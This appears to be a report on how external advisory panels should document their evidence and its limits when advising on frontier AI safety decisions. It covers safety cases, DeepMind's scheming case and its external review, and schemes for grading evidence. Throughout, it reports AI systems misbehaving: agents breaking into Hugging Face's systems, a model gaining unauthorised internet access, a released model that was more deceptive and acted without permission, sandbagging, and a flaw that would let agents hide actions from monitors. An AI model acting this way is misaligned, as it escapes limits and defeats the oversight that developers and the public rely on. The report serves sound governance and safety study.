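# How external advisory panels should state their reasoning and limits when advising on frontier AI safety decisions

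## What are external advisory panels, and which frontier AI decisions do they advise on?

An external advisory panel is a group of experts from outside a company's management who advise on a decision but do not make it. This report covers decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The advice usually goes to a developer, the company that trains such a system and in most cases decides what happens to it next, though governments also seek such advice. Medicines regulators and nuclear authorities have worked with outside experts for decades. The practice is new in frontier AI, and companies and journalists sometimes use words like "panel", "council" and "advisory group" for bodies that sit inside the company or have real power over it.

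A panel's advice also differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The developer normally writes the safety case, and OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outside experts may read the whole argument, test parts of it or never see it.

Demand for outside judgement rose sharply in 2026, largely because of events at OpenAI. In July, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they had six days on site in all (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI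 paused training of its most capable models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Developers had meanwhile begun to promise outsiders an ongoing presence inside their companies. Anthropic, a rival developer, pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the agreements' terms appeared much more restrictive than Altman's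 promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The decisions

OpenAI divides the life of a model into three stages. During research, it trains and tests the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and during external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Other developers have comparable checkpoints, though each words its policy differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies state when a developer will test a model, such as during training and before and after deployment, and under what conditions it will halt development.

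The first type of decision is whether to start a training run, let it continue or resume it after a stop. OpenAI had to decide whether to resume one in the autumn of 2026. It barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, announced that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and that the groups said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have known of the findings before it resumed training, but the public did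 not. METR and Redwood were also reporting on weaknesses, which is not the same as advising a company whether to resume.

Using a model inside the company is a separate decision from training it, even though no customer touches the system. OpenAI made both decisions together in October, resuming internal use of its most advanced models on the same date as training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. An adviser would have good reason to assess the two decisions separately. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees give the model real work and wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Evidence that a sandbox holds is therefore good support for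 training a model but much weaker support for letting it work on the company's own code.

The clearest case of a public release decision in 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. OpenAI cites it as an example of withholding a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. No outside panel's advice on that decision is public.

The remaining decision is whether to loosen an existing safeguard. For example, OpenAI now believes the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access, and it may later want to relax that rule. Public examples from 2026 of outside advice on such a step are hard to find. None of the posts OpenAI listed on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November has a title announcing an outside panel's opinion on this or any other decision.

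### Who the outside bodies are

An advisory panel weighs material and recommends a course of action, while evaluators test a system or its safeguards and report the results. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which OpenAI named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are evaluators. OpenAI has not asked them to recommend for or against a release.

Auditors compare a company's practice with a written standard. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supports it with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit can show how well a developer protects the files that make up a model, but the standard does not cover whether the model would deceive its users.

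Scientific panels summarise knowledge for governments. The best-known one in this field is the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on the panel and its procedures, 30 countries take part, along with representatives of the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, and the panel advises the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its principles call for the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree and allow for a note of dissenting views, which is good practice for any panel. The members advise on the text of the report, and developers do not wait for their view before releasing a model.

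For the work of evaluators and reviewers there is a finer classification. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum presents it as a description of emerging practice, since no agreed standards exist, and leaves auditing and regulatory compliance out. It distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation.** Outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may re-run tests, most usefully where a result sits just below a danger threshold. They may examine the design of a test and ask, for example, whether a "capture the flag" hacking exercise measures offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Or they may carry out what the Forum calls a holistic review, in which they follow the developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
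- **Robustness.** Outsiders apply methods of their own choosing to see whether the developer's conclusions survive. This includes adversarial testing, where they try to get round the safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders lend specialist knowledge or extra hands that the developer lacks. They may design a test for a specialised field, and they spend less effort on judging the developer's claims.

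OpenAI calls all four organisations in its November agreements independent assessors, but the agreements cover more than one of these functions. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is confirmation. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it, which is closer to robustness. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, and ITPro reported that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. This looks much like supplementation. A favourable finding from Goodfire would therefore mean something different from one by Apollo, even if both did their work perfectly.

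An advisory panel in the strict sense, which meets from time to time and works mainly from documents, would do something close to a holistic review. The Frontier Model Forum considers such reviews valuable because reviewers can catch gaps in an argument that testing alone would miss, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also identifies several weaknesses. Documents describe a system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system in operation. The review captures one moment, while models and safeguards keep changing. Reviewers who do no hands-on testing will not find new ways around a safeguard as well as a dedicated attacking team would, and two groups of reviewers with different expertise may reach different conclusions from the same documents. A panel could reduce some of these weaknesses by commissioning its own tests, but it would then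 need about as much time and access as an evaluator.

The Forum adds that outside assessment complements a developer's internal safety work and does not replace it. It also concedes that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. This admission is more credible because the Forum's members buy these services and might be expected to call the supply adequate.

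### OpenAI's internal review bodies

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the company, although an outsider could easily take the group's name for that of an external panel. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, defines the group as an internal, cross-functional body of OpenAI leaders. The group recommends what level and type of safeguards a frontier model needs before deployment, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

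The Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Fortune (2025) called it a "safety panel" in connection with an interview with its chair, Zico Kolter. Its powers go beyond advice, because the nonprofit can use it to require the company to mitigate risks, according to a September update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring. It is unclear how fully the committee can use that power. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's critics, told Fortune that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff and play a robust role.

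Paul Christiano's move to the OpenAI Foundation's board illustrates the difference between advising and overseeing. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and joined the board in September 2026. In a statement from the Foundation, the board's chair said that his technical judgement would strengthen the committee's work. Christiano could have sat on an advisory panel as an outside researcher, but as a director he shares the power of oversight and responsibility for how the board uses it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

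Outside experts have a less defined role in this arrangement. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents a justification, including the foreseeable conditions in which that justification may no longer hold. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and from external experts inform the document "as available and appropriate". This wording lets the company decide when outside advice is appropriate, so readers of the final justification cannot assume that any outsider contributed to it. The internal steps are also somewhat flexible. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

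Another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council, is harder to classify. Its name became public in October 2026, in an open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, was addressed to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, and said that all of them "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the three for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The reply, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, does not mention the council. Neither the letter nor the reply names the council's members or describes its remit, and no advice from it appears to be public. The three researchers had worked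 at OpenAI and presumably had reasons for writing to the council, but their letter is thin evidence and does not establish whether the council's members come from outside the company or whether anyone consults them about particular models.

### How few true panels there are

Strictly defined, an external advisory panel is a group of outsiders who advise on frontier AI safety decisions. Such panels are very rare, and none appears to have published an opinion on whether a developer should train, use or release a particular model.

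The closest example is OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, announced in December 2025, when the company began to plan as though each new model could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short report for Bloomberg, described an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners into close collaboration with the company's teams. The members were to help assess risks, according to Techzine's *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models*. The council's subject is relevant but covers only one kind of danger, and close collaboration with technical teams sounds more like working consultation than like a body that deliberates separately and then issues an opinion. If the council has given a formal view on any model, it has not become public.

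OpenAI has also convened outside groups on other subjects. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) brings together researchers who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. They advise on what healthy interactions with AI should look like. Their advice is relevant to the design of products such as ChatGPT but has little bearing on whether a frontier model is safe to train.

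In July 2025, an advisory board that OpenAI had convened to make recommendations about its nonprofit structure published a report arguing that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. The board recommended that a nonprofit continue to control the company. This shows that outsiders chosen by a developer can publish a recommendation and their reasons for it. The report was about the company's structure, and no report of that kind has yet appeared on the safety of a particular model.

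## Why is a panel's advice not a safety case?

If an outside panel published an opinion on a particular model, it would probably be answering a narrower question than the developer's. The developer writes a safety case to determine whether the model, together with its safeguards, users and setting, is safe enough. A panel usually examines only some of the material behind that case.

### How a safety case is built

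Engineers in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). One example from frontier AI is the safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and the table below draws on their account.

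| Part | Purpose | In Google DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | To state the conclusion that the author will defend | The model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned |
| Context of use | To limit the claim to a system, a setting and a period | Use inside the company, for this model and its immediate successors within four months |
| Sub-claims | To break the top claim into smaller statements that people can check | Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness; the model lacks at least one of them |
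| Evidence | To give reasons for believing the sub-claims | Published research and threat modelling on what severe harm requires; test results on what the model can do |
| Arguments | To justify each step from evidence to sub-claim and from sub-claims to top claim | A model that needs two abilities and lacks one of them cannot cause the harm |

Stealth here means the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed, and DeepMind set the threshold at the level of the most capable humans. Situational awareness means a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

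The arguments in a safety case are easy to overlook. A low test score supports a safety claim only once someone explains why a model that fails artificial tasks would also fail at real sabotage.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step between them. For example, a model may have deliberately performed badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, in which case its low score would not show that it lacks the ability. Whoever writes the safety case can answer a defeater with further evidence or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise they have to estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

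The developer normally writes the safety case because it holds the evidence and takes the risk. Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend that the organisation write the case and take responsibility for it. But an author tends to look for confirming evidence and may profit from a favourable conclusion, so outsiders should review the case. The company's leadership then decides, as OpenAI's does after hearing from its internal Safety Advisory Group.

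According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, if something goes wrong after release, the people responding can return to the safety case to judge whether the existing safeguards are sufficient.

AISI also distinguishes a safety case from a safety framework, which sets conditions for all of a developer's systems. A safety case tests one system against those conditions, so gaps in the framework can carry over into the case. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI required safeguards for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It placed sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. A safety case could have met all the requirements of that framework without addressing either of these two dangers.

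### What a panel answers instead

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is a good example of a narrower question, although Apollo is an evaluator and not an advisory panel. OpenAI describes the work of its outside assessors as complementing its safety cases. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months on four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. As Mowshowitz reports them, the claims are:

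- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If Apollo confirmed all four claims, OpenAI would know much more about subversion, but it would still have to establish that its sandboxes hold, that outsiders cannot steal the model and that employees do not give it too much access. The four claims also depend on each other. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. An advisory panel with a few days and a folder of documents would probably cover less than Apollo.

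### A worked example with four claims

A partial finding can leave much of a safety claim untested. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot reach the internet during training. Its engineers have identified four possible routes out: the sandbox, a shared cache of web pages, an employee's account and the outer boundary of the network. The security of each route is a sub-claim, and the developer's claim is false if any route is insecure. A panel of security experts examines the sandbox and the cache and gives each a 95% probability of being secure, but it does not examine the other two routes.

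The top claim requires all four routes to be secure, so it cannot be more probable than any one of its sub-claims. Its probability is therefore at most 95%. It reaches 95% only if the sandbox and the cache would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and the account and the boundary are certain to hold whenever the other two routes do.

The panel's two confident findings are compatible with any probability from 0 to 95% for the top claim. The probability could be as low as zero because the network boundary might be wide open, and nothing the panel examined would reveal it.

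Now suppose that other reviewers examine the remaining routes and put each of them at 90%. The ceiling falls to 90%, the probability of the weakest sub-claims. To find the floor, add up the chances of failure: 5% + 5% + 10% + 10% = 30%. If no two of these failures ever happen together, there is a 30% chance that something fails and a 70% chance that the top claim holds. Any overlap between the failures raises that figure, so 70% is the lowest possible value. For any number of sub-claims with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the general rule is:

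max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) ≤ P(top claim) ≤ min(*p*ᵢ)

To combine the sub-claims into a single figure, we have to assume something about how they are related. If they are independent, meaning that the security of one route doesn't affect the probability that another is secure, we can multiply their probabilities to get 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73. That leaves about a 27% chance that the model can get out, even though we judged each route at least 90% likely to be secure.

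The four routes may well not fail independently, because a single configuration mistake could open both the cache and the boundary. If failures overlap in this way and each route's own probability of failure stays the same, the chance that all four are secure would be higher than 73%.

The calculation also assumes there are only four routes. If there is a fifth, the 90% ceiling still applies but the 70% floor does not. The developer needs a separate argument that its list is complete, and a panel does not test that argument by checking items on the list.

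The arithmetic reverses when safeguards back each other up. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. If any one layer would be enough to prevent the harm, the top claim is at least as probable as the best-supported layer, so if a panel puts one layer at 95%, the top claim is at least 95% probable. Shared causes of failure are dangerous in this arrangement because one mistake could disable every layer. Nobody can tell how much a panel's finding supports the top claim without knowing how the developer's claims fit together, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case disputed how its claims fit together.

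### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

The review team's six members each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They were reviewing a published safety case, not advising on a pending decision, and they had little contact with DeepMind, the developer. DeepMind clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public material, mainly the paper containing the safety case, DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card (a short public description of the model). If DeepMind had a detailed hazard analysis or a full description of its oversight arrangements, the reviewers did not see it.

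They used Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. It aims for enough confidence that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers lay out the claims, arguments and evidence, search every part for defeaters, and may write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate. Bloomfield also co-wrote the paper, so its favourable assessment of the method is not independent.

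Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that group discussion would not narrow their thinking. They found many of the main problems at this stage. The team then checked the scope and logic of the case, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

#### What the reviewers found

The most basic problem was scope, because DeepMind's top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while its argument is about harm through scheming inside the company. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether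 DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

The reviewers then asked which system the claim was about. In practice, a model works with tools, stored memory, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers described such a system as 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. The other components can supply what the model lacks. A model with little situational awareness might find the relevant facts in its instructions, and an account with overly broad permissions could give it access it would otherwise have to work out how to get.

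DeepMind and the reviewers also disagreed about how the claims fit together. DeepMind reasoned that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, so showing that Gemini lacked one of them was enough. The reviewers argued that a model with only one of these abilities could still cause severe harm, so DeepMind should show that Gemini lacked both.

If the evidence made each inability 90% probable and the rest of the argument were sound, the top claim would be at least 90% probable on DeepMind's reasoning, but between 80% and 90% probable on the reviewers'.

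The reviewers cited two accidents to show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the UK alone lost an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

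CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both accidents show how much damage one change can do once it has passed ordinary controls, which is strong evidence against DeepMind's broad top claim. They are weaker evidence against its argument about scheming, because neither involved anyone trying to evade oversight.

DeepMind had also claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and it described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past against all but the most skilled people.

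The reviewers found the test results more convincing. For each body of evidence, they asked whether they would be more likely to see it if the claim it was meant to support were true than if it were false. They judged that DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacked such stealth in real use. The results on situational awareness followed the same pattern.

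The team did not publish probabilities for these judgements because it considered the inputs too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related. These are also reasons to be cautious about putting exact percentages, like those in the four-route example, on a real safety case.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already identified. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open but complained that it had neither measured the remaining risks nor explained why it considered them acceptable.

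#### What was left of the case

After the review, the case supports a much narrower conclusion, that one model's poor performance on a particular set of stealth and awareness tasks is some reason to doubt that it could scheme successfully inside the company. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the top claim to match or add arguments that address the other ways a misaligned model could cause harm.

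Barrett and colleagues did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and their approach made a critical verdict likely. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy because they wanted to counter the bias of people who write safety cases. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. An exploratory research paper would look incomplete by that standard. They acknowledge that the gaps in the case reflect the current state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

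#### What they recommend to other reviewers

Most of their recommendations would suit an advisory panel. Reviewers should begin by asking which decision the safety case supports, what harm it rules out, which system and setting it describes, and how long the case remains valid. The last question is especially important in AI. Developers are trying to improve models' planning and awareness of context to make products more useful, and those improvements could invalidate a case that depends on a model lacking these abilities.

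Before reading the developer's analysis, reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and how rigorous the safety case needs to be. They should ask the developer which parts of its case are weakest, ideally after forming their own view. If the developer has to keep evidence confidential, it should at least disclose that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

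The team spent much of its time filling gaps in what DeepMind had published. With closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis. A panel can also give useful advice, and save time, by saying early that it does not have enough material to assess a claim.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

DeepMind's case was about using a model inside the company. In late September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which addresses an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes it as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans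 to make training AI models safer* (2026).

The technical safeguards fall under three headings:

- **Alignment.** Developers should clean up training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn rewards. They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this would block further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from the current training run. They should also attack every service that the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.
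- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert a member of staff to serious misbehaviour and pause the run automatically. Records of what the agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

The operational practices are closer to what an advisory panel would care about. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), they include recorded dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom are company staff. A panel's opinion could inform their decision, and the recorded dissents would show an outside reader where the company's own experts had doubts.

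OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November it counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The two statements are compatible, since a company can start writing documents in the form of a safety case long before they reach the standard of other industries. The Frontier Model Forum similarly reports that some developers and outside researchers are beginning to explore documentation inspired by safety cases.

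Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but he did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they rely on listing the remaining risks. The four-route example has the same weakness, because the developer could secure every listed route and still miss a fifth.

A list of good practices is not yet an argument that a system is safe. "We attack our own sandboxes" describes an activity. To use it in a safety case, OpenAI would have to state what the attacks establish, how strong the attackers were, and how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed. A panel could usefully ask OpenAI for this information.

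### How thoroughly someone checked

Two panels may examine the same claim with very different rigour. *Frontier AI auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) addresses this by defining four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits. The levels range from time-limited audits of a system (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should hold up even against attempts to deceive the auditors (AAL-4).

These levels are for auditors with deep access to non-public information, and a panel that reads documents for a few days would probably struggle to reach even the lowest. Panels can still use the idea to avoid describing every kind of check as "reviewed".

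High assurance on one claim does not make up for claims that nobody examined. In the four-route example, the panel might study the sandbox with the best methods available and raise its confidence from 95% to 99%. The top claim could still have any probability from 0 to 95%, because confidence in the cache remains at 95% and two routes remain unexamined. The panel therefore has to state in its opinion which claims it checked and how thoroughly.

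### If no adequate safety case is possible yet

A developer might object that this compares a panel's advice with something that does not exist. If nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for a frontier model, partial advice is the best available, and criticising it for being partial seems unfair.

In 2024, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* argued that tests of a model's abilities were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. UK AISI expected that much more capable models might need different arguments and evidence. It also warned that that year's safety case sketches would not provide high confidence, and it was unsure how much formal structure was appropriate. It aimed to map the uncertainties and open problems.

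Models have since become far more capable, and the arguments meant to replace the earlier ones are not ready. Barrett and colleagues conclude from experience in other industries that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment when nobody understands the model's inner workings. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration, which also suggests that the new arguments are not ready.

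The premise is weaker for narrow claims. A claim about one version of a model, in a sandbox without internet access, for a few weeks of training, has fewer parts than a claim that the model could not cause severe harm anywhere in the company. Developers may be able to write adequate safety cases for such narrow decisions first.

Partial advice can still be worth having. In the DeepMind review, six people working part-time with almost no special access added ten defeaters to the ten the developer had found. A safety case that is complete on paper doesn't guarantee safety either, as the one for Britain's Nimrod aircraft showed.

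But the objection does not justify going ahead on partial advice alone. If nobody can examine the network boundary in the four-route example, the floor for the top claim is still zero. The developer can delay training, restrict what the model can reach or add another layer of protection. It can also accept the risk, but then it should say so openly and not cite the panel's opinion on the sandbox as its justification.

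Partial advice is a much stronger reason to stop than to proceed. When a top claim needs every sub-claim to hold, a panel that finds one of them false has refuted the whole claim, however little else it examined. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra followed this pattern, although it relied on internal tests rather than a panel. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI could act on those findings without a complete safety case, but to release the model it would have needed good reason to believe every claim on which its safety depended.

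## How can a panel show which evidence it did and did not review?

A panel needs more precise terms than "reviewed" to show which claims it checked and how thoroughly. It can review a safety test by running it again, reading the raw results or listening to an engineer describe them, and these give very different reasons to believe the result. In the example of the four routes to the internet, a reader who knew only that the panel had "reviewed network security" would not know that it never looked at two of those routes.

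### Six grades of evidence

Frontier AI has no agreed scale for marking these differences. The grades below are a synthesis of current practice, based mainly on distinctions that METR makes in different words across its published reviews.

- Reproduced independently: the panel ran the test itself, or repeated the developer's analysis and got a comparable result.
- Examined in original form: the panel read the raw material, such as logs, code or complete test results.
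- Read only in the developer's summary: the panel saw the developer's description of the material but not the material.
- Stated by staff or attested: an employee told the panel something, or the company gave an attestation, which is a formal statement that something is true.
- Requested but refused or redacted: the panel asked for the material, and the developer withheld it or removed the confidential parts.
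- Known to exist but not requested: the panel knew about the material and did not ask for it, perhaps because it ran out of time.

A grade shows how closely the panel examined a piece of evidence, not how good the evidence is. A panel can reproduce a badly designed test perfectly and still learn very little from it.

Some grades need a note. For material the panel examined, readers need to know how much of it the panel read and who chose the sample. For redacted material, they need to know who couldn't see it. METR, for example, often reads passages that Anthropic removes from the public version of a document, so only the public has to take them on trust. Readers also need to know whether a developer refused to supply something or was unable to. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for access, and a panel that did the same would make refusals much easier to spot.

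Panels will probably be most tempted to leave out the material they never requested, because that gap is their own doing.

The list should also give the system version and a cut-off date. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) named the two versions it had tested, including the final one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the start. One date may not be enough, since a developer can change its monitoring system while the model stays the same. A panel should give separate dates for the model, the safeguards and the last evidence it received.

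Suppose a developer asks a panel whether its staff can safely use a new model to write code inside the company. The panel states that its evidence covers the model version of 2 March and the monitoring system as it stood on 9 March, and that it received the last documents on 20 March. Its table might look like this.

| Evidence | Grade | Extent or reason | Conclusion it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
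| Test of whether the monitor catches deliberate sabotage | Reproduced independently | Panel re-ran all 50 cases and added 20 | The monitor catches most known kinds of sabotage |
| Logs from a trial among staff | Examined in original form | 300 of 9,000 sessions, chosen at random by the panel | Misbehaviour in ordinary use is rare |
| Tests for sandbagging | Read only in the developer's summary | Raw results arrived too late | The model is no more capable than its scores suggest |
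| Claim that training did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning | Attested | Written statement from the head of training | The model's written reasoning is a good guide to its intentions |
| List of systems that the model can change | Requested but refused | Developer cited security | Undetected misbehaviour would do limited damage |
| Incident reports on the previous model | Known to exist but not requested | Panel ran out of time | The trial was long enough to reveal typical problems |

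Suppose the panel found no misbehaviour in the 300 sessions. If 90 of the 9,000 sessions (1%) had contained some, a random sample of 300 would have missed all of them only about 5% of the time. The panel can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, as long as it would recognise any misbehaviour it saw. It could not draw that conclusion if the developer had picked the sessions.

The refusal to share the list of systems affects the opinion more. Without the list, the panel can't tell how much damage an undetected action could do, so it should offer no view on that. If the panel wrote only that it had "reviewed tests, logs and statements from staff", readers outside the company wouldn't know it hadn't seen the list.

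### GPT-5 and the developer's assurances

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 depended partly on things METR could not check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them strategically about its abilities, sabotage their work or replicate itself outside human control. It expected this to hold after a further improvement no larger than the step from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to gpt-5-thinking.

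Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for that task length was 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR also had an AI monitor read 789 of the model's test runs, including its written reasoning, and the monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). People who read some of the runs found that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested and changed its approach.

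For the remaining evidence, METR relied on OpenAI's own statements. It had asked OpenAI to respond to an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended. OpenAI asserted, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of nothing that would contradict METR's core results. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

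METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have faked its results, but it considered this unlikely, partly because of these assurances from OpenAI. An example with made-up numbers shows why the assurances mattered. Suppose an honest model has a 95% chance of producing clean reasoning traces, and a sandbagging model whose reasoning is readable has a 30% chance. Clean traces would then multiply the odds that the model is honest by about three (0.95 ÷ 0.30). But if training had taught the sandbagging model to hide its intentions, it might have a 90% chance of producing clean traces, and the same evidence would multiply the odds by only 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

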